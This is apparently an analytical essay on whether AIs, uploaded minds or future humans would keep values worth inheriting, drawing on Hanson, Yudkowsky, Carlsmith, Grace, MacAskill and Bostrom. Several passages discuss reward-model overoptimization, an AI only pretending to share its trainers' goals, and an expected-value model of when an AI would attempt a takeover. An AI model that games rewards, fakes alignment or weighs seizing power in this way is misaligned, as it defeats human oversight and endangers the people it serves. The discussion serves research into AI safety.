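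When values change over generations, the people who hold the old values still live out their lives. A violent takeover would kill some eight billion people who wanted to keep living. That would be terrible even if the killers later built a civilisation we would have admired, so someone can object to it without worrying about what people will value in the year 3000.

Fast change makes this difference smaller. If a decade holds 500 years of change, people will live alongside more powerful descendants who are very unfamiliar to them, and Hanson expects conflict between them. Aaronson told him that people can accept change of 1% per generation, even if it eventually leads to a very different world. He said an abrupt takeover is more worrying, partly because we would have less chance to influence whoever replaces us. At fifty times the speed, Aaronson's 1% becomes about 40% in one generation,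 which few people would find reassuring, with or without AI. But conflict between generations can end in many ways other than extermination.

Hanson argues separately that AIs would be no more murderous than people. He expects designers and customers to want AIs that think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit into human jobs. He also expects companies to test them for deception and odd behaviour. He adds that law and social disapproval do more than kindness to restrain violence today. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings, but they don't, partly because whoever starts such a revolution may become the target of the next one.

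Carlsmith finds this part under-argued. An AI could fit into the economy without having values much like ours, and laws that protect humans may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power. Retirees are also a poor comparison because every worker expects to grow old and wants the rule against robbing the old to last until then, whereas no AI expects to become human.

A commenter under Carlsmith's essay gave Hanson better support. Clever people could in principle unite against everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group with common interests, and AIs may not either. Any AI that hears of a planned revolt might report it, just as each new recruit to a human conspiracy might expose it. Another commenter replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned, and that otherwise the outcome for humans might be much the same even if the AIs never formed one coalition. Humans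 could, for example, be caught in a war between rival AIs.

### Asking the ancient Greeks

Hanson's argument has more force when applied to the fear of a worthless future, which people usually test by imagining how people in the past would judge us. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, told Hanson that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of our world and see a lot of good in it, including longer lives, better houses and less disease. He thought they would have mixed feelings about our values at first but would accept most of them on reflection, including the rejection of slavery.

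Hanson answered with a list of things that might horrify them: we have abandoned their gods and family lineages, show less respect to elders and authority, put romance above duty to the family, and indulge ourselves. Mowshowitz said most of the old rules existed to keep society prosperous and orderly. In his view, people worshipped Apollo largely for practical reasons, and would stop minding that we don't once they learned those reasons were gone. Hanson thought few people see their feelings about marriage, children or death in such practical terms, and that argument rarely changes those feelings.

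Mowshowitz also applied the comparison to past values. He would not be delighted by a civilisation that spread across the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, but he would be mostly fine with it. He would feel the same about most past human societies, and he credited this to how biological humans work. This is some evidence that human values have stayed within a tolerable range so far. But his own values descend from such societies, and the evidence covers a few thousand years when change was mostly slow.

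Carlsmith thinks the Greek test is easy to misapply. We are glad the Greeks didn't force their values on us, but almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If we accidentally created a civilisation that wanted to maximise suffering, it would be grateful we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they had left us alone. If Aristotle would have come to see on reflection that slavery was wrong, stopping later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

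Hanson can't easily use that answer, because he denies that reasoning has driven much of the change. As Carlsmith reads him, he holds both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection and that we should be as hands-off about our descendants as they were about theirs. Together, these views imply that we should allow a future we would hate even if we fully understood it. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be, but he grants the point for the sake of argument. If human values will drift until the world is worthless to us, and we care about the future having value, then we have a reason to exert more control over how those values change, with or without AI.

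Shaping future values need not mean freezing present ones, since we can leave room for changes that we would approve of after reflection. It also isn't brainwashing, because steering events so that one person comes into existence instead of another doesn't alter the mind of anyone who exists. Carlsmith is still uneasy about it and thinks people who work on alignment should be too. In his next essay, he argues that there is more reason for unease if even small differences in values lead to very different futures, because we would then have reason to control other humans too.

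Hanson thinks that stopping values from drifting in a competitive world would require power over all of it, and he considers world government too hard and too dangerous for now. He also fears that a humanity afraid of its descendants would never let colonists leave for other stars, and would slowly decay at home. He prefers strange descendants to these outcomes. This is a judgment about which risk is worse, and someone could accept his whole account of history and still make the opposite choice.

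### A broken superpower

In the last few years Hanson has himself become much more worried about cultural change, for a different reason. He fears that human culture is losing its ability to keep people alive and numerous. He came to this view by wondering why so many cultural trends would lower birth rates at once, since he traces the fall in birth rates to about half a dozen of them.

He explained his answer to Ivan by describing every possible culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cultures grow and have offshoots inside an adaptive region of that space, and shrink and die outside it. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and the cultures drift too. Natural selection keeps some of them inside only if the region moves slowly, the cultures don't drift too much, there are many of them, and being inside is a large advantage.

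In 1700, conditions were good for weeding out harmful customs. Most people lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each with about a thousand people. Many of these communities were close to starvation, and neighbours soon absorbed any that adopted a harmful custom. The economy took about a thousand years to double, and people mostly tried to do things as their parents had. Governments then turned peasants into citizens of one or two hundred nations, often by force, and in the last century the world's elites have come to resemble one another closely. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) also reports Hanson's view that such a monoculture is a historical anomaly. Famine and war now destroy far fewer cultures, and both circumstances and customs change much faster.

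Hanson supports this picture with comparisons from biology and business. More of today's species descend from ancestors in fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs and rainforests, than from those in large continuous ones. Industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. He thinks competition between whole groups matters more in both cases than one would expect. His claim about elites is weaker because it relies a good deal on his impressions of people he meets, and he accepts that cultures still vary in some respects. Selection has not stopped either, since some religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, are still growing.

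Even if Hanson is right, an "adaptive" culture is only one that is good at surviving and spreading. The peasants of 1700 kept customs that worked, whether or not they would have chosen them. A culture could recover its ability to grow by giving up much of what its members love, and one that has much we value could die out. In his earlier argument, Hanson measured the future by its distance from present values, but here he measures it by survival.

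In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson says he has become a bit more optimistic about cultural drift, provided that human-level AI or emulations arrive before our civilisation falls. Most people don't want capitalism to control more of human life, but they seem readier to let it control the lives of AIs, and he thinks it could select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. People might block this if they love AIs enough to protect them from the market, or fear them enough to force them to follow human culture. He hopes for an attitude between the two.

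A reader asked why we would want more adaptive AI cultures, "insofar as the obvious adaptation would be to cut ...". The reader also accused Hanson of mixing up several meanings of "adaptive". A culture may be good at spreading, or good at helping its human members have children, while an AI may be adaptive because it earns money for its owner. Modern capitalist countries do well at earning money for owners but have very low birth rates. Hanson's cure might well keep some complicated civilisation going when a human one would have faded, by exposing the most capable minds in the world to the kind of competition Lila feared and treating attempts to keep those minds close to human values as an obstacle.

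## How much is lost if values differ slightly?

Most people who answered Hanson assumed that human descendants would stay closer to our values than AIs would. That is reassuring only if values close to ours lead to much better outcomes than distant ones. Value fragility, a well-known idea in AI safety, is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues them with extreme power. If it is true, a successor who shares nine-tenths of what we care about might leave us as little of value as an AI that only wants to make paperclips.

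### Yudkowsky's thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 blog post, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use when they revise their morals.

He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thought that even this would exist only if someone who valued it worked to create it, and that most possible minds would have no reason to.

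Yudkowsky's examples each remove one thing from an otherwise human set of values. Without boredom, a mind might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing so. And a mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this was possible.

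Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without anything like boredom. Trying new things is useful, but an efficient planner explores only until it has found a good enough option, then repeats it. The human wish for novelty for its own sake is, in his view, an accident of how we evolved.

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. If aliens had evolved just these few, he wrote, "we might even want to be friends". By this account, a mind could differ from ours in many ways and still be a decent successor. Readers have often drawn the broader lesson that any error is disastrous, but that claim needs its own argument.

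### Extremal Goodhart

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says the closest thing to a formal argument he has found is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. In the "extremal" version, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes, two measures agree over a familiar range of cases, but strong optimisation (a hard search for the highest-scoring option) pushes beyond that range. The warning signs may be invisible while the search is weak.

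Suppose there are ten units to divide between two goods, x and y. A values the square root of xy, so A wants some of both and gets no value if either is missing. B values x + 0.9y, so B likes both goods almost equally but will always give up one for enough of the other. If someone drew the amounts of x and y at random from between 4 and 6, A's and B's scores would have a correlation above 0.99. Someone who saw only those cases could easily conclude that A and B wanted the same thing.

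Now let B divide the ten units. If each good must stay between 4 and 6, B picks (6, 4), which gives A about 4.90 out of a possible 5. With no limits, B picks (10, 0) and A gets nothing. B's values are the same in both cases. B also gains very little by leaving A with nothing, since B values (10, 0) at 10 and A's favourite division, (5, 5), at 9.5.

The harm comes from B's indifference to variety, combined with A's need for it, which is much like Yudkowsky's case of the mind without boredom. The lower weight of 0.9 on y does almost no harm by itself. If B had diminishing returns from each good, and valued √x + 0.9√y, it would choose roughly (5.5, 4.5) even with no limits, and A would get 4.97.

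### What the mathematics supports

Researchers studying more general versions of the problem usually treat the measure as the true goal plus an error, then look at the outcomes with the highest scores. An outcome can score that highly because it is excellent or because it has a huge error in its favour. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, which roughly means that extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

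Carlsmith's version of the argument relies on the correlation disappearing at the extremes, so that a top score on the wrong values doesn't predict the score on the right ones. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a "benign" case in which the correlation disappears while the goal keeps improving, so a lost correlation is not enough to show that value is lost. Other cases are much worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that optimizing a measure harder can make the goal infinitely bad, even when the error is small and averages zero at every level of the goal. This can happen if the very largest errors are most common among the worst outcomes.

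*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also provides some experimental evidence. Researchers selected and trained for answers that scored highly on a reward model, a system that predicts how highly a judge would rate each answer. A separate "gold" model served as the judge. As optimisation increased, the judge's scores rose and then fell. The researchers expected extremal Goodhart to be the main reason. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, for instance, the reward model would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. The problem was smaller with larger reward models.

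*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) adds that such a decline shouldn't occur if the errors have light tails and are independent of the goal. It attributes the measured decline to a lack of independence, since the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones.

A slightly wrong goal can ruin everything, but it won't necessarily. The result depends on how much the two sets of values differ in extreme cases, and nobody has measured that for any two people, let alone for a person and an AI.

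### Leaving out the nose

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace objects that the standard examples involve a special kind of small difference. Yudkowsky sets a whole component of value, such as boredom, to zero, which implies little about smaller changes. One could just as well call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but an AI trained on photographs of faces almost never does. Grace thinks that forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, which was closer to the plan for AI in 2009.

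She also found it hard to describe a disaster that would follow from a realistic error in an AI's values. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little more about satisfaction relative to joy. She couldn't see why either would be a catastrophe, even across a whole galaxy. She made an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' goals, because its real goals could be almost anything.

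One weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator is used to produce typical faces, not the most face-like image possible. *Embedded Agency* makes the general point that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimising too hard leads away from what is typical. In the example above, B values y nearly as much as x, yet ends up with no y.

Still, Grace is right about an important class of differences. Two agents who both want a mixture of the same goods, only in different proportions, can each do very well in a world that the other designs. Anyone who claims that a small difference is dangerous has to explain why it would grow at the extremes.

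### Human paperclippers

Carlsmith grants Grace's point about the examples, but he is more interested in what follows if people accept the argument. It applies to any two agents whose values differ, not just to humans and AIs, provided one of them gains enough power. Humans share genes, brains and ways of growing up, but the argument includes no standard for how much similarity would be enough. So it may also rule out enhanced humans and emulations as our heirs, and present-day humans as heirs to one another.

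Some of Carlsmith's friends would approve of repeating the best experience forever, or of living in a machine that supplied experiences with no contact with reality. Yudkowsky offered both outcomes as examples of a worthless future. If the friends still held these views after reflection, they would in effect be paperclippers relative to him.

People who seem even more alike can want futures that differ just as much. Classical utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They often read the same blogs and think in similar ways. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians might even disagree about exactly which form of pleasure is best, so that one faction would see almost no value in another's hedonium.

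AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* describes a similar case in which a utilitarian and a Christian both work to reduce poverty. Given far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might see the other's future as a radical loss. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to San Francisco train lines that share a stretch of track. Passengers can take any of them for a few stops, but then the lines separate and end in different cities.

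If people's values have diverged, reflection might not make them converge again. Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs are corrected when predictions based on them fail, but that nothing comparable corrects an agent's values. MIRI's Nate Soares expects the first AIs to have a messy collection of conflicting drives, with final goals that depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts, and Carlsmith observes that this description fits people too.

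He then extends this reasoning. If small differences in values are fatal, you can't trust anyone else with the future, or yourself next year, because a book, a love affair or even indigestion may have slightly changed your values by then. You could safely give power only to your present self. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. But anyone who uses value fragility as an argument against AIs has to explain why it doesn't lead to this conclusion, and that explanation may also exempt some AIs.

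### Convergence, saturation and shared power

Most people might reach similar values if they reflected for long enough. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Good evidence for it would be people from very different traditions coming to agree on moral questions as they learned more, without pressure to conform. The evidence would also have to show that those who gain power are among those who reflect. In a later essay on value fragility and AI takeover, Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful, though he presents his views as guesses. He expects that slightly different versions of one person would often end up with the same values, and he would not be surprised to find other people's ideal futures "pretty great".

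In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) also consider full agreement unlikely. They find it more plausible that some people will converge on good values and then bargain with everyone else, although threats and extortion could destroy the gains from bargaining.

Another possibility is that human values saturate, meaning that extra resources eventually add almost nothing. Much of what people want is for themselves, their families and their communities. If a tiny part of a galaxy could satisfy all of this, the rest would be available for other purposes. This argument requires evidence that all of a person's desires saturate, since most of the resources will end up going to any desire that doesn't. Carlsmith also notes that if saturation solves the problem, people could try to build AIs whose values saturate too.

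A little goodwill might do just as much. Suppose B, in the example, gives A's satisfaction a tenth of the weight it gives its own. B then chooses about (8.5, 1.5) instead of (10, 0). A gets 3.54, roughly 70% of the maximum, and B gives up less than 2% of its own satisfaction. Concern for others can prevent a total loss even when values differ. But B has to care about what A actually wants, because if B were kind in some way of its own that involved more x, it wouldn't help.

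Finally, nobody may ever have total control. If A and B each control five of the ten units, and A benefits only from its own, A divides them evenly and gets 2.5, which is half of the maximum, whatever B does. Carlsmith thinks that much of the alignment problem is really about the balance of power. People with different values have always lived together partly by relying on laws, incentives and rival powers, so they have not had to find out what their neighbours would do with total control.

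This is reassuring only if there is reason to expect that power will stay divided as technology advances, and that people with decent values will hold enough of it to protect themselves. Having many rulers isn't enough, because competing AIs whose only goals are to make staples or thumbtacks might divide the world between them and leave no humans in it.

It is less clear how someone fares when nobody in power shares their values. Suppose we add a third agent, C, who values 0.9x + y, and give B and C half the units each. B makes five units of x, and C makes five units of y. If they live in separate territories, A finds nothing of value in either. If their goods circulate in one economy, A could find the mixture perfect. In his later essay, Carlsmith reports that many people expect a world of many agents to be less fragile, and that he hasn't seen a strong explanation of why. Part of the explanation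 may be that the agents' goods can mix. If so, a galaxy split into private estates would be a worse prospect than one where many agents live together.

A commenter under *An even deeper atheism* offered a simpler reason to doubt that agents with different values are bad for us. Population growth adds people who don't share our values and reduces our share of power, yet hardly anyone would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good reply to the claim that every newcomer is a threat, but it is weaker when the newcomers arrive with more power than everyone else combined. The commenter accepted that AIs could be very bad for us if they were warlike or united against humans.

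### When fragility matters for a takeover

Carlsmith's later essay separates whether an AI would take over from what it would do afterwards. The fragility of value bears most directly on the second question. If an AI with slightly wrong values ruled the world and optimised it hard enough, the result might contain little that we value. But this depends a good deal on how hard the AI optimises. If it stuck to ordinary work, an AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness and honesty might behave almost exactly like one with the right ideas.

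If taking over were extremely easy, fragility would matter much less to whether an AI tried. An AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a world run by humans might still take over to get the last 1% if it had nothing to lose by trying. Even an AI with ideal values might take control for benevolent reasons.

Fragility becomes important again when a takeover is difficult, because the AI must compare a risky attempt with what it would get under human rule. Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of success, and success is worth 1 to the AI and failure 0. The attempt then has an expected value of 0.3. An AI that expects 0.9 from a human future has no reason to try. But if human values, pursued to their limit, would leave the AI with only 0.1, much as a paperclip maximizer would leave humans with little they value, the attempt looks attractive.

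A group of emulations or enhanced humans could also reason this way about everyone else, and everyone else could reason this way about them. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power, and to leave others a decent outcome, could make both sides less desperate. Such promises would be useful even if fragility were false, because a group that believes in it may still act on it.

### Missing most of what was possible

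In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a society most of us would admire could miss most of the value within its reach. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. By their measure, a future falls short of half if a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of the future in question.

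Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with no war and very little suffering. It might still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice. It could be far too small, if the ideal future would fill many galaxies. It could mistreat digital minds, or give them so many votes that human values disappeared. Its people could have the wrong theory of wellbeing, and pursue bliss when friendship and achievement mattered, or the reverse. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view, though they don't claim to know the right answers.

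They suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, so one low factor drags down the whole. Their simplest model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Only around 1.5% of futures reach even half that.

In the model, however, severe flaws are very common. If each factor fell between 0.8 and 1, the average future would score 0.59, and a large majority of futures would be mostly great. Multiplying the factors makes one terrible factor disastrous, but it doesn't show that terrible factors are likely. To argue that they are, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many past societies accepted slavery and that, according to many moral views today, something is seriously wrong with the modern world.

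They also argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures counts as mostly great. If value grows in proportion to resources, even a perfect civilisation across the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Views that cap value can be fussy too. Suppose that one star system of good things gets halfway to the cap on good, and one star system of bad things gets halfway to an equal cap on bad. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if even one part in 10²² of it were bad. The views that avoid being fussy subtract bad from good, then put a low cap on the difference humanity can make. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these views have serious problems.

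Their conclusion is hard to accept for anyone who would refuse the gambles. As they admit, it implies that we should hope for a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction over a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that hoping for a gamble doesn't make it right to take one. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, their summary of the essay, raised the more basic difficulty that people don't agree on what "best" means. The reader thought it plausible that humanity hadn't thought the matter through, but also imagined the person in charge of the first superintelligence saying they preferred chaos and suffering.

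Moorhouse conceded in *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse* that scoring futures as fractions of the best creates a "missing mood". A future that achieves one hundred-thousandth of the possible value may sound barren, but our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher. He also thought that views which simply favour keeping humanity going were "not totally doomed". This concession is important for comparing heirs because a future can be a tiny fraction of the best and still be full of people glad to be alive, whereas a universe of paperclips has nobody in it.

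### Are people close enough to one another?

People's values are probably similar enough to each other to meet the lower standard of a future worth having. Most people have the three qualities at the top of Yudkowsky's list, and most want some friendship, comfort and novelty rather than an endless supply of one thing. They disagree mainly about the proportions, and the version of B with diminishing returns shows how little value can be lost as a result. Grace describes human values as a region rather than a single point, and even one person might end up in different parts of it, depending on how their reflection went. Anyone who would accept a future run by other humans should also accept one run by AIs whose values fell inside that region.

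The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because no human has ever had the kind of power the argument is about. Those who came closest to absolute power over a country, such as Stalin, are not encouraging examples. We also choose friends and leaders under conditions that hide the relevant differences in their values. A person who wants one good above all others may look ordinary while laws, rivals and a limited income keep their choices within the usual range.

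Being human is therefore a useful sign of acceptable values, but it doesn't guarantee them. A future controlled by a person who followed one theory of value to its limit could be worse than one controlled by an AI that had learned to want many different things. *No Easy Eutopia* sets a higher standard, by which even ordinary people might prevent one another from getting most of what they hope for, because someone who wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives and someone who wants to leave them untouched can't both get their way.

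Emulations and enhanced humans would start with values in the human range, which gives them an advantage over an AI whose values we can't check. That advantage would last only as long as they kept their sympathy and their taste for variety. They might be able to edit out either trait, or they might be displaced by competitors who had.

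## Would uploaded minds keep human values under competition?

An emulation has a head start over AI on human values because it is copied from a human brain. Whoever made the copy could skip teaching it what they want and checking whether it learned this correctly, both of which AI developers have to do.

Competition could remove that advantage. Emulations could multiply instantly and might have to compete for a living, and the traits that make someone good company may not be the ones that earn money.

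### What the virtual fly can do

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to preserve it, cut it into very thin slices, scan the slices, and trace every neuron and connection. The slicing would destroy the original brain. Researchers would also need to know how neurons respond to signals and change with experience.

A fruit fly's nervous system appears to be the largest that anyone has both mapped completely and tried to simulate. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a demonstration that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made public in March. A software model of 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections controls a simulated body, which walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The simulated fly can't form memories, because nothing in the model changes with experience. In September, researchers released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system,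 including its equivalent of a spinal cord. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that it has about 166,700 neurons. A human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons.

Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these demonstrations work and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't cover the whole path from the senses to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, makes little use of what it sees and can't handle other tracks.

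A wiring map shows how many connections join two neurons, but not how strong or slow those connections are, or how each neuron behaves electrically. Mineault describes a 2024 model of a fly's brain by Shiu and colleagues that filled these gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and multiplying each connection count by a single constant, found by trial and error. Even this crude model showed some simple behaviours. But flies' brains are very alike, and their wiring determines much of what they do, while learning shapes far more of a mammal's cortex. Success with a fly is therefore weak evidence that a copied person would stay the same person.

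*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains how an emulation's values could drift even without competition. Most current models keep the connections between neurons fixed, so a copy of a person built this way might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes but couldn't learn. To build one that learns, researchers would need the rules by which connections change over hours and days, and these rules seem sensitive to small chemical differences. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as the right person and then change, much as someone might after years on a drug.

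The essay also estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing roughly $40,000 an hour, and would run at most about five times as fast as a biological brain. It predicts that purpose-built AI will remain far cheaper for almost any mental work. This conflicts with the best-known arguments about emulation, made between 2004 and 2016, which mostly assume that emulations will be the best workers available.

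### From copying to subsistence

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) questions the belief that evolution will keep producing higher and better forms of life. He argues that we have no strong reason to expect things to go well by default, and he describes, without predicting, how they might go badly even if life kept becoming more complex and intelligent.

Bostrom argues that average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. Most people today are richer than their ancestors because this has happened for about two centuries, partly because people have fewer children than they could support and partly because children take so long to grow up. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. If evolution had adapted us to the modern world, men would be eager to donate to sperm banks. Given enough time, selection would favour people who wanted more descendants.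 He mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average.

Uploading would remove both limits. A copy starts as an adult with all the skills of the original, so a population of emulations could double within days. Suppose the economy doubled every four weeks, far faster than today's economies grow, while the population doubled every week. After four weeks, the economy would be twice as large and the population sixteen times as large, so average income would fall to an eighth of its original level. Expansion into space wouldn't help for long, because even at the speed of light, the supply of new resources would grow much more slowly than a population that copied itself without limit. A welfare programme that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

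Employers would push in the same direction. Drawing on Hanson's economics, Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that as long as an emulation earns more than the rent on its hardware, somebody can profit by making another copy. Each new copy pushes wages down and rents up. If an hour's work paid $50 and an hour's computing cost $5 (invented figures), copying would continue until the two were equal. Emulations would then earn just enough to keep running, and any slightly more productive group could outbid the rest for hardware.

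This could happen even if most people didn't want it. A single emulation willing to copy itself without limit would have more than eight billion copies after 33 doublings, if there were enough computers to run them. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that at least some people alive today would copy themselves this way, and would give up their leisure if it helped them multiply.

### Minds that outsource themselves

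Bostrom then describes two ways this economy could destroy what we value. In the first, neuroscience advances until people can separate the parts of an emulated mind, such as its skill at arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An emulation stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better module when it needs one. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life.

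Some emulations would rather do these things themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. They would be less efficient than their rivals and would lose ground over time. The result might be a complex society of modules and vast colonies of modules, in which nothing was conscious. He calls this an "uninhabited society", and it resembles the world of unconscious machines that he later gave as an example of flawed realisation. A company can be more complex than any of its employees, but we don't suppose that it feels anything, and we close it without guilt when it no longer benefits anyone.

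A language module might work well only with the arithmetic module it developed alongside. If so, minds of roughly human size and shape could stay competitive. Economists explain the existence of firms in a similar way: dealing with outsiders is often more expensive than keeping related work within one company. Bostrom accepts that human-like minds might stay competitive but sees no good reason to count on it. Human minds may be efficient only within the limits of living tissue, which can't duplicate its best parts or send large amounts of data between brains.

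### Nothing but work

In the other scenario, consciousness survives but most of what we enjoy disappears. Humour, love, games, art and friendship fill much of human life. Our taste for them was useful to our ancestors, but it may not stay useful. The most successful emulations might be the ones most willing to do dull, repetitive work without a break, such as "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They might not be unhappy if selection had also removed their wish for anything else.

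Bostrom considers whether play might be useful enough to survive competition. Many animals put on extravagant displays because these are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous tail, and jokes and dancing may likewise demonstrate a quick mind or a fit body. Emulations might keep such habits for the same reason. But many displays exist to attract mates, which emulations don't need because they can be copied. Emulations could also let an auditor inspect their minds directly, much as a lender today would rather see a bank statement than an expensive watch. And a display can use up resources without being worth anything, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

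Bostrom also doesn't think that the less efficient kind of mind must always die out, as it might among plants. Intelligent agents can form alliances, and advanced ones might commit themselves permanently by letting others inspect and control their motives. If a war broke out, some agents that still enjoyed life could bargain their way into the winning coalition and be safe from then on. But even without a war, such agents might survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because most of the resources that could have supported good lives would go to something else.

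### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

One remedy is to stop the dangerous kinds of mind from appearing. Emulations could avoid random errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change as they learn and improve themselves, often unpredictably. To prevent this completely, a society might have to ban experiments and stay as it is forever, which Bostrom finds undesirable in itself. It would also have to deal with people who were willing from the start to give up everything for growth.

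He would prefer to change which kinds of minds succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their consciousness and their pastimes. It wouldn't have to eliminate the others, since robots that feel nothing could be very useful as long as they didn't take over the resources everyone else depended on. He doubts that a free market would achieve this on its own. More productive agents might steal from less productive ones, or influence governments to favour them. And even if millions of people wanted happy minds to exist in the distant future, each might leave it to the others to pay.

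However, a local government with such a policy would fall behind its rivals. If two regions began at equal size, and one economy doubled every month while taxes and subsidies stretched the other's doubling time to 1.1 months, the first would be about 4.5 times as large as the second after two years. People in the slower region could foresee this and might abandon their policy long before they lost. Bostrom concludes that if evolution leads somewhere terrible by default, only a singleton could prevent that outcome, because a singleton has no rivals to overtake it.

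This is less drastic than it sounds, because he counts many arrangements as singletons. They include a world dictatorship, a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, the permanent coalition that might win a war, and even a moral code that is widespread and strong enough to enforce itself. His claim is therefore close to saying that only effective global coordination can solve a problem of global competition. He leaves open whether anyone should work towards a singleton now, because of the danger of permanent repression.

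### Hanson's more cheerful version

Hanson describes much the same economy in *The Age of Em* and finds it acceptable. Most of his emulations are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They earn little more than it costs to run them and work most of their waking hours. The economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans can no longer compete for jobs and live on their investments.

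Hanson thinks emulations can live decently in this kind of poverty. They don't get hungry or ill, and they can spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings that cost almost nothing. They still have friends, fall in love and tell jokes. Most people in history lived near subsistence, and most of them presumably thought life worth living. If emulations felt the same way, there would be an enormous number of worthwhile lives.

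Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how much people could alter an emulation. Hanson expects brains to remain so hard to understand that people could copy them and make small adjustments, but not separate them into parts. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario requires minds that can be divided into modules. Hanson also describes a short era, perhaps only a year or two by the calendar but much longer for minds that run fast, while Bostrom asks where the competition would eventually lead. Both could be right, since Hanson's world could turn into one of Bostrom's scenarios as neuroscience improved.

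Even in Hanson's version, the full range of human values would not survive. Employers would choose the few hundred originals mainly for how well and how willingly they worked. Each copy might keep its own values unchanged while the values of nearly everyone else disappeared from the working population.

### Copies that agree to die

Shulman argues that what he calls superorganisms would win this competition. These are groups of related emulation copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Ant colonies follow the same pattern in nature.

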